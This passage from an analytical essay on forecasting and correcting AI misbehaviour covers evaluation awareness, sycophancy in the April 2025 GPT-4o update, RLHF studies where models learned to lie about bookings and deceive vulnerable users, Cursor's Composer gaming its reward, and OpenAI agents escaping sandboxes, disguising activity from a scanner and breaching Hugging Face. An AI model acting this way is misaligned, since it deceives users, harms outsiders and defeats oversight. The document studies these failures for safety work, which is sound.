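A test predicts little about behaviour in use if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. OpenAI states that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The simulation study measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways, all on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. A monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Another monitor looked for metagaming, any reasoning about how the model will be graded or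 overseen.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

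Ordinary tests are almost perfectly recognisable, mostly because of their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution". The 5 per cent of real conversations that looked like tests came largely from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

The figures in the second column show only that the model can recognise a test when asked to. They do not show that it considered whether it was being tested while answering, let alone that it changed its behaviour. The last two columns come closer to showing this, but they depend on the model writing down that it suspects a test. The similarity between simulated and real chat use is the study's most convincing result because it appears on three different measures.

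Models were even slightly less likely to suspect a test in the simulation than in real use. In a discussion of the short forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggested this was because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly. The participant said this happens more in real use than in a simulation without working tools. If that is right, the simulation looks natural partly because it leaves out some of these problems.

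### Agents that act on the world

The method is harder to apply to agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and changing files. A single task may involve hundreds of actions, and each depends on the state of other systems at that moment. Letting an untested model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly in only 11.6 per cent of cases. The researchers then gave the second model a copy of the program code from the time of the task, the record of the original run, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access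 to network services. The third model's error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Later models have been better at recognising tests. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the simulation won 42.6 per cent of these contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of 54,218 simulated Codex tasks, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original runs was 0.76 per cent. Those runs came from several models, so the comparison is not exact, but the simulated and original runs no longer matched almost perfectly, as they had for chat.

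The simulation also indicated that Astra would behave better than Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a security control or deleting data without permission. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested. This is some evidence that Astra didn't behave well only because it noticed the test. But Astra may also have noticed it in the remaining tasks, because the monitor counts only awareness that appears in the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

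Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested more often in outside testers' runs. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found such mentions in 41.1 per cent of its runs at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low level of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence either way.

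Small details of a test can matter as much as awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly prohibited using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A forecast based on one wording would be wrong by a factor of 30 for users who chose the other. Only a record of real instructions can show which wording is common.

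The simulation of agents had indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that were seriously unwanted than GPT-5.5 would. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own employees' use of the model. This one check supports the method for programmers at OpenAI, but they are not typical of the people who use agents elsewhere.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

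Any test by sampling has a limit that better realism can't remove. If a failure occurs with probability p in each reply, the chance that n independent replies contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the same limit of about 3/n as for staged releases. A developer who examines 300,000 replies and finds no failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 100,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the corresponding limit for 100,000 replies as 3 in 100,000.

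Whether an upper limit of 1 failure in 100,000 replies is good enough depends on how many people use the product. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could produce 1,000 failures daily. The limit holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only half, the true rate could be twice as high.

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

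Developers can partly get round the limit by sampling the dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If 1 per cent of conversations touch on weapons, 300,000 replies without a failure, drawn only from those conversations, would show that they contribute fewer than one failure in 10 million replies overall. But this sample would not measure failures in the other 99 per cent, so the developer has to know in advance where the danger lies. Ordinary tests have the same weakness, which is why Williams and colleagues want to keep adversarial testing alongside their method.

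Unknown kinds of failure are even harder to predict, because no grader checks for them. The researchers had predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 at a rate above about 3 in 100,000, and their audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion depends on the audit detecting anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for its sensitivity comes from one case. When run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit would have discovered calculator hacking before release, but that fault was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it when they ran this test.

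### When the test population is a different one

In an older example from medicine, a model performed worse in a new setting than its developer had reported. Epic, which makes patient-record software, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the first a higher risk score 76 to 83 per cent of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on some 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found that it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

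The hospitals could discover this because sepsis eventually becomes apparent and doctors record it. A chat assistant's developer often has no record of which users received bad advice.

Williams and colleagues also tested how accurate forecasts remain when the users change. They had three GPT-5 models continue 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 63.9 per cent of the time. For ordinary chat, forecasts therefore lose surprisingly little accuracy when they use conversations that are two or three years old and come from different people, and outside auditors could use this public data today.

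Forecasts were much less accurate where people's habits had changed. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, such as misreporting what a tool returned. Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. People in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to do such work, so their conversations contain few situations in which these failures could occur.

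### A forecast made from earlier use

Supporters of one-time calibration could cite the simulation study as evidence that tests before release can predict behaviour in use. They would be largely right about large changes in ordinary chat. If a new model misreports its tools three times as often as the last one, a developer can discover and fix the fault before release, whereas a developer who relied on feedback alone would learn of it only after users had encountered it.

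But all of these forecasts relied on data from deployment. The conversations came from people using the previous model, and the no-change forecast, which the simulation failed to beat overall, was just the previous model's monitored error rates. The researchers also needed data from after release to discover that their test environment was at fault. A developer who stopped monitoring a model after release would have no recent conversations with which to test the next one, and no way to know how far to trust the result.

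Like iterative deployment, the simulation should work best when each model resembles its predecessor and people use it for the same things. Williams and colleagues say their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in capability. When a model gains new abilities, people make new kinds of requests that old conversations don't contain. The ability to work alone for long periods may be one such jump, and OpenAI's tests missed failures in a model that had it.

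A new kind of product may have no earlier conversations to simulate from. The developer can write prompts by hand, with the drawbacks described above, or let a small group use the product under supervision and base simulations on what they do. OpenAI did the latter when testing its programming agents, with its own employees as the first users. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on how closely later customers resemble those employees. Customers may have fewer backups and understand less of what the agent is doing.

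## Whether signals from users are good enough to learn from

Watching a product's first users helps its developer only if their reactions reveal its faults. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings. The users who tried the update before release liked it, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days of releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

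OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated ChatGPT model geared towards pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

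OpenAI finishes its models with reinforcement learning, scoring their replies with several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

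A small change in how training signals are weighted can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs data scores the flattering one 0.5 points above the candid one. If the thumbs data has 30 per cent of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.06 points higher overall (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5). At 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores 0.02 points higher.

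Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users' | The group seemed to like it |
| Expert testers who talk to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

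OpenAI sided with the users over the experts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In a harsher account, summarised by The Decoder, The New York Times reported that a candidate version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both of them OpenAI gave more weight to a measurement of what users liked than to the judgement of experts.

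The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day.

Deployment signals therefore helped to cause the fault and also revealed it. One reason is that ratings and complaints reflected different things. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and people can enjoy flattery once but tire of it later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The company also used the two signals differently. Training on ratings pushes a model towards whatever raises them, while a person who reads complaints can notice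 a problem that nobody thought to measure.

OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help with flattery that people tire of. It would do less for someone whose delusion the model supports, since that person may stay satisfied for months. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. These measures address the problem more directly.

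### How training enlarges a small bias

A thumbs-up is a measurable proxy for a good answer, so it is subject to Goodhart's law. Ratings are useful for finding bad replies, but training favors replies that score higher than ordinary ones, and some of these score well because they please users more than they help them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how fast this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and ask how often the model endorses it. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another, their result reduces to

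new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βg).

Here g is the extra reward for agreeing with a mistake instead of correcting it, and β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose raters have a mild bias, preferring the agreeing reply in 62 per cent of comparisons. The standard model for turning comparisons into rewards then gives a g of about 0.5. A model that at first agrees with 20 per cent of mistakes changes as follows.

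| Training pressure β | Mistakes the model agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 93% |

A small bias in ratings does more damage the harder a developer trains on them, because the training has no fixed target at which to stop. A biased thermometer does less harm because a thermostat has a fixed target, so the error stays the same size.

In general, whether training increases sycophancy depends on whether agreement is more common among high-reward replies than among the rest. Sycophancy can rise even when corrections score higher than agreement on average, if a few agreeing replies score extremely well, because strong training favours the highest-scoring replies. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

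They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example, the developer would subtract 0.5 from the reward for agreement, and the model would go on agreeing with 20 per cent of mistakes. To apply the penalty, someone has to recognise when a reply endorses a belief and when that belief is false, which is hard when the belief concerns a disputed diagnosis or a business plan.

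### Models that learned whom to deceive

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced much worse behaviour in a laboratory. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and collected new conversations with the updated model.

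In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported the error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users of a therapy chatbot said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. The original model had hardly ever shown these behaviours in these settings, but they appeared within a few rounds of training.

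The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, and it gave them harmful encouragement while advising everyone else properly. This happened even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. Average satisfaction and a random sample of conversations would have looked fine, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

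Two remedies helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data. This barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which would have given a developer false reassurance. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making one, which was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

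Reading the model's reasoning would not have settled the matter either, because when the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users rewarded bad advice, so the experiments don't show how many real people would reward it. They concede that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the model more highly, was unrealistic. The result for 2 per cent of users therefore matters most, because a developer can hardly assume that no one rewards bad advice. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. All these models are old and small by the standards of 2026, but the incentive comes from the ratings, and a more capable model should be better at exploiting it.

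### Small models retrained every night

Kongsilp (2026) studied this kind of learning for much longer in *Learning through Discernment*, a November preprint covering 127 runs of between 14 days and a year. Kongsilp gave small language models 30 tasks a day and retrained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, few enough to run on a phone.

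In most runs the model had to find and buy a product in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user then reacted in words. A test of 50 other shopping tasks scored the model from 0 to 100. Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge and also ran the model without any learning.

| Judge | What it goes by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Whether the purchase matched the request | 63 |
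| User's verdict, read without error | Whether the user expressed approval | 42 |
| Separate reader (first version) | The user's request, words and next move | 40 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | Its own steps, its purchase and the user's words | 23 |
| No learning | Nothing | 14 |

The separate reader is a second small model that classifies whether the user's reaction expresses approval. It stays fixed during a run, so the learning model cannot alter it. The reader's score comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.

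Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. By day 7 they averaged 55, or 45 if they also used feedback from the user, and by day 14 all their scores had fallen. Kongsilp ran five of the models that also used feedback for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and ended the year averaging 5, with three of the five at zero. A model trained on true outcomes scored 61 at the end of the same year. Storing the nightly changes in other ways didn't prevent the decline. Between 17 and 47 per cent of the attempts that the self-judging models learned from were failures.

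### Polite reactions to failure

In these first experiments the users reacted plainly to what they got. Kongsilp then made them behave more like people, who often thank a shop assistant for trying and leave. One user asked for loafers, and when the model bought nothing, replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" A second version of the reader gave this reply its highest score, so the failed attempt became an example for the model to learn from.

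Three of the five runs with this reader collapsed on the first day and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three such reactions. A model that has learned from a failure fails more often, so more users thank it politely for trying, and the reader accepts more failures. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96 per cent of lessons were failures.

The first night mattered so much because the reader accepted at most six attempts, and one bad lesson could make up most of the training. Across all three versions of the reader, seven of 20 runs learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

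A third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores thanks for effort, sarcasm and silence. It mistook 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after one bad lesson. The test slightly favours the third version, because Kongsilp built that version after seeing the failure and included an almost identical reaction among the examples in its instructions.

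Because clear verdicts were rare, caution left the four surviving runs with only about two attempts a day to learn from, compared with 20 for models that knew the true outcome. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although very few of their lessons were failures. The cause is unknown. It may be the shortage of lessons, though other runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting a model that knows the true outcome to two lessons a day.

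### Customers who can't see the result

In a final experiment, the models worked in customer service for an airline and a shop. The customer could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The third reader understood the customers correctly, and their gratitude was sincere, but the agent had failed in 80 per cent of the conversations this reader accepted. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not completed the task.

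The larger model's success rate on all its exam tasks fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days. Learning from customers wasn't the only cause, because the same model's rate also fell, to 13 per cent, when it was trained on true outcomes. With three runs of each, the gap between 4 and 13 could be chance. The true-outcome runs learned mostly from airline tasks, which were easier for the model, and got worse at other tasks. The 80 per cent figure is better evidence than the falling scores, because it means that even a perfect reader of reactions would pass on the customers' mistakes.

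In the 14-day shopping runs in which the model learned anything, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, since a collapsed model can produce only failures to learn from. The first-night comparison is cleaner because the models all started at about the same level.

The study is weaker evidence about large commercial models. All of its users were simulated, and the shopping models learned little except to complete a purchase before running out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something in 99 per cent of exam tasks, up from 19 per cent before training, but the purchases matched the requests no better. A single bad lesson would probably not ruin a larger model trained on thousands of lessons a night. But customers who can't see the result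 are a problem for models of any size.

### What worked in 2026

Other researchers got useful results from users' reactions in the same year, mostly by taking more information from each one than a yes or no. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the next message a user sends. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers show the same model the complaint and calculate how probable each word of its first answer now is. The superfluous words become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to produce them in future. If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 60 to 6 per cent, the training signal for that word is the natural logarithm of 0.06/0.6, or about −2.3. An unrelated next message,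 such as a sum to work out, changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and one measure of mathematics and coding fell slightly. The conversations came from older GPT models, so the model in training had no chance to influence the users it learned from. None of the main tests measured whether the trained model gave in more easily to a user who was wrong. They warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from a malicious one.

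Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to make a model learn only what each user remark justifies. They split a message into parts and sort the parts into three groups. A correction of a factual error is a "Fix", because any valid answer needs it. A request for an analogy from the kitchen is a "Spec", which suits this user but not everyone. An unrelated request for a poem is a "Null", and the model learns nothing from it. One set of added weights learns the Fixes as default behaviour. A second set learns to decide whether a finished answer needs an optional refinement. This second set also needs training examples that show when to do nothing. Without them, accuracy on an instruction-following test dropped from 69.7 to 57.6 per cent.

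Li and colleagues also compared simulated with real feedback. They called feedback fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified the problem and could be acted on. Fully usable feedback appeared in 97.0 per cent of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4 per cent of tasks with real users. Matching the two sets for type of task barely narrowed the gap. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is. Li and colleagues' own method gained more from simulated than from real feedback on one of the two models they tested.

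In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe an agent that learns without changes to its weights. After each task, it writes a short rule for similar situations and stores it in an external memory that it can search later. They tested the agent on 97 banking tasks, each attempted four times. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent without memory could already search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, so the gains come from the stored rules.

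| Study | Signal | Before or without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Follow-up messages in real conversations | 49.3% wins against a reference model; 83.9% of prompts with all instructions followed | 51.9%; 85.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Simulated feedback, sorted | Average test score of 49.2 (best rival method 49.6) | 55.9 |
| Li and colleagues, Ministral3-14B | Real feedback, sorted | 63.8% wins; 65.9% of prompts with all instructions followed | 66.4%; 69.7% |
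| Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large | Success or failure only | 6.4% of attempts succeed | 10.3% |
| Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large | Corrections after failures | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Tablan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections after failures | 24.8% | 39.7% |

The banking gains are proportionally the largest, but they come from the most reliable feedback. A program compared the final database with the correct one, so the feedback was never wrong. No bank could count on that from its customers. The agent also repeated each task after receiving feedback on it. On the first attempt, which began with an empty memory, it did no better than the agent without memory. Each condition ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. Still, the rules are more than stored answers, because each model also improved when it used rules written by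 the other. Staff can also read a mistaken rule and delete it, whereas a mistaken lesson in the model's weights is hard even to find.

### A product retrained every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its commercial coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its usual tests and releases the new version if nothing has become much worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

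In A/B tests, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and the company reported them. They are also close to what the company trained the model to achieve, so they are weaker evidence that the code is better.

Composer twice learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated its reward. The model calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 30 per cent chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. An invalid call was therefore better for the model's average reward on any task with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as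 failures.

In the second, less obvious case, Composer lost reward for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This habit is hard to recognise in a single conversation because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. Staff saw in their monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

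Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. In both cases the company did find and fix the fault. The argument works best for faults that programmers notice, such as code that doesn't run. Code with a security hole that nobody discovers for a year will earn the same reward as sound code. Each release may also change who uses the product and what they ask of it, which would change the data for the next round of training.

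### When a signal is usable

People need to see an outcome before they can judge it. A customer of the shop's refund assistant can tell at once whether it was polite, but learns only days later whether the money arrived. A rating at the end of the chat is therefore a fair signal of tone but a poor signal of whether the refund worked. The shop could use its payment records instead, or ask again a week later. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning a product or repeating a request, because they don't do these things to be polite. Nobody has tested this over long periods, and behaviour can also mislead, as the rate at which users came back did in ChatGPT's A/B tests.

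Failures also have to stay out of the lessons, and how many get in depends on more than the quality of the judge. Let s be the share of tasks on which the system succeeds, t the chance that the judge accepts a success and f the chance that it accepts a failure. The share of failures among the lessons is then

(1 − s)f / ((1 − s)f + st).

On the shop tasks in Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, before any learning, the reader accepted 50 per cent of successes and 6 per cent of failures. If a system succeeded on 90 per cent of its tasks, about 1 per cent of the examples it learned from would be failures. With the same reader, that share would rise to 32 per cent at a success rate of 20 per cent, and to 70 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent. Learning from users is therefore safest for a system that already works well. If its success rate starts to fall, more of its examples will be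 failures, so a developer should stop the training early rather than wait for the system to recover. On the airline tasks, the reader accepted 6 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, so even a system with a 90 per cent success rate would get more than a third of its examples from failures.

Finally, the model must not be able to influence its judge. Kongsilp kept the judge's weights fixed, which stops the model from changing the judge but not from changing the user whose reaction the judge reads. The therapy chatbot of 2024 won approval by telling vulnerable people what they wanted to hear, and an accurate judge would have recorded that approval. Learning from old conversations avoids the problem for one round, but it returns once the developer releases the model and trains on the conversations that follow.

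A developer can limit the damage by keeping some signals out of training and using them only to detect problems. The shop might train its assistant on ratings but only monitor how many customers write again about the same refund. If thumbs-up ratings rise from 80 to 88 per cent while repeat enquiries rise from 5 to 9 per cent, the assistant may have become better at ending conversations pleasantly but worse at getting customers their money.

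## Whether correction comes in time and settles down

Accurate feedback can still come too late. A customer whose refund never arrives may wait a week before writing again, and until then the assistant keeps making the same mistake with other people. Delay can also cause new errors, because a developer who acts on old measurements may keep correcting a fault that no longer exists.

### Counting the failures before the fix

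For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, the expected number of failures before the fix takes effect is

failures = rate × volume × delay.

Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. At that rate, a hypothetical service that sends 100 million replies a day would have 35,200 cases daily, or about 105,600 before a fix that took three days. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, there would be about 7,300 cases before the fix. If only 1 per cent of users had the new version, there would be about 1,060 cases in three days.

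The delay usually has several parts. Suppose staff need two days to notice the fault, half a day to find the cause and half a day to release the fix. An instant alarm would save the first two days, but 35,200 failures would still occur. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, the rollback alone took about a day.

Developers who rely on complaints also have to accept a minimum number of failures before they learn of a fault. If one affected user in 1,000 complains, about 1,000 failures will occur on average before the first complaint, whatever the size of the service. The hypothetical service would reach that number in about 40 minutes, and a service with 100,000 replies a day would take four weeks.

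The formula counts all failures alike. A user can redo a wrong sum, but nobody can make a leaked file private again.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI caught one group of failures while only some of its own staff were using the system, a model it described in July 2026 that can work on a problem for hours or days. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a security barrier blocked them. OpenAI reports that this one often looked for a way round, and that the company's existing tests had not captured that behaviour.

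OpenAI staff set the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that kept it off the internet, and submitted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Although the leaked idea was harmless, closing the submission would have come too late to contain a dangerous one.

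In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner was looking for. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time would miss where they were leading.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which the model had been bad at, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

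OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. The replay is a lenient test because the developers had designed the safeguards around these same failures, and a replayed model doesn't always try the same thing again.

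OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. This is the best case for correction after release, or at least after a very small one. People noticed the fault, had the means to stop the system and changed it before outsiders could use it. But the new safeguards, which covered staff using the model for work, did not cover every test the company was running.

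### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the day it realised that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking cybersecurity tests and were supposed to work alone, without internet access. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some then searched other companies' computers for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe the many warning signs that came before anyone stopped the tests.

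| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The people who handle the July outage do not learn what this means |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the message board | Staff on call decide that the test can go on |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings down the shared service | The security team removes exposed credentials and rebuilds the service, and testing resumes |
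| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has caught an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI does not yet connect the attack with its tests |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI starts to stop the tests, and makes the connection a day later |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. More frequent measurement would not have shortened this delay much, because the 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in and the staff who read it let the test continue. The July repair quickly fixed the outage but did not address what the agents were doing. By 8 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, and the agents were back on the internet and leaving messages again.

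Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI named its models five days after the announcement. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The intrusion had been over for almost a week by the time OpenAI found the cause through its own alarm.

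OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring. An alert also doesn't help if the person who receives it decides to wait, as happened in June.

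OpenAI also left out the safeguards it puts around its public products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. The test therefore measured a system that no customer would use, and exposed outsiders to it. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into computer systems was more than 100 times lower when it ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

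Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and repair its servers, but it could not take back what the agents had copied, which according to Axios included four private collections of code. Agents had also put some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, so the lasting damage seems small for an attack that ran code on 41 production servers. OpenAI's correction did not keep the damage small, because it began after the agents had finished.

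### An alarm that did not stop the run

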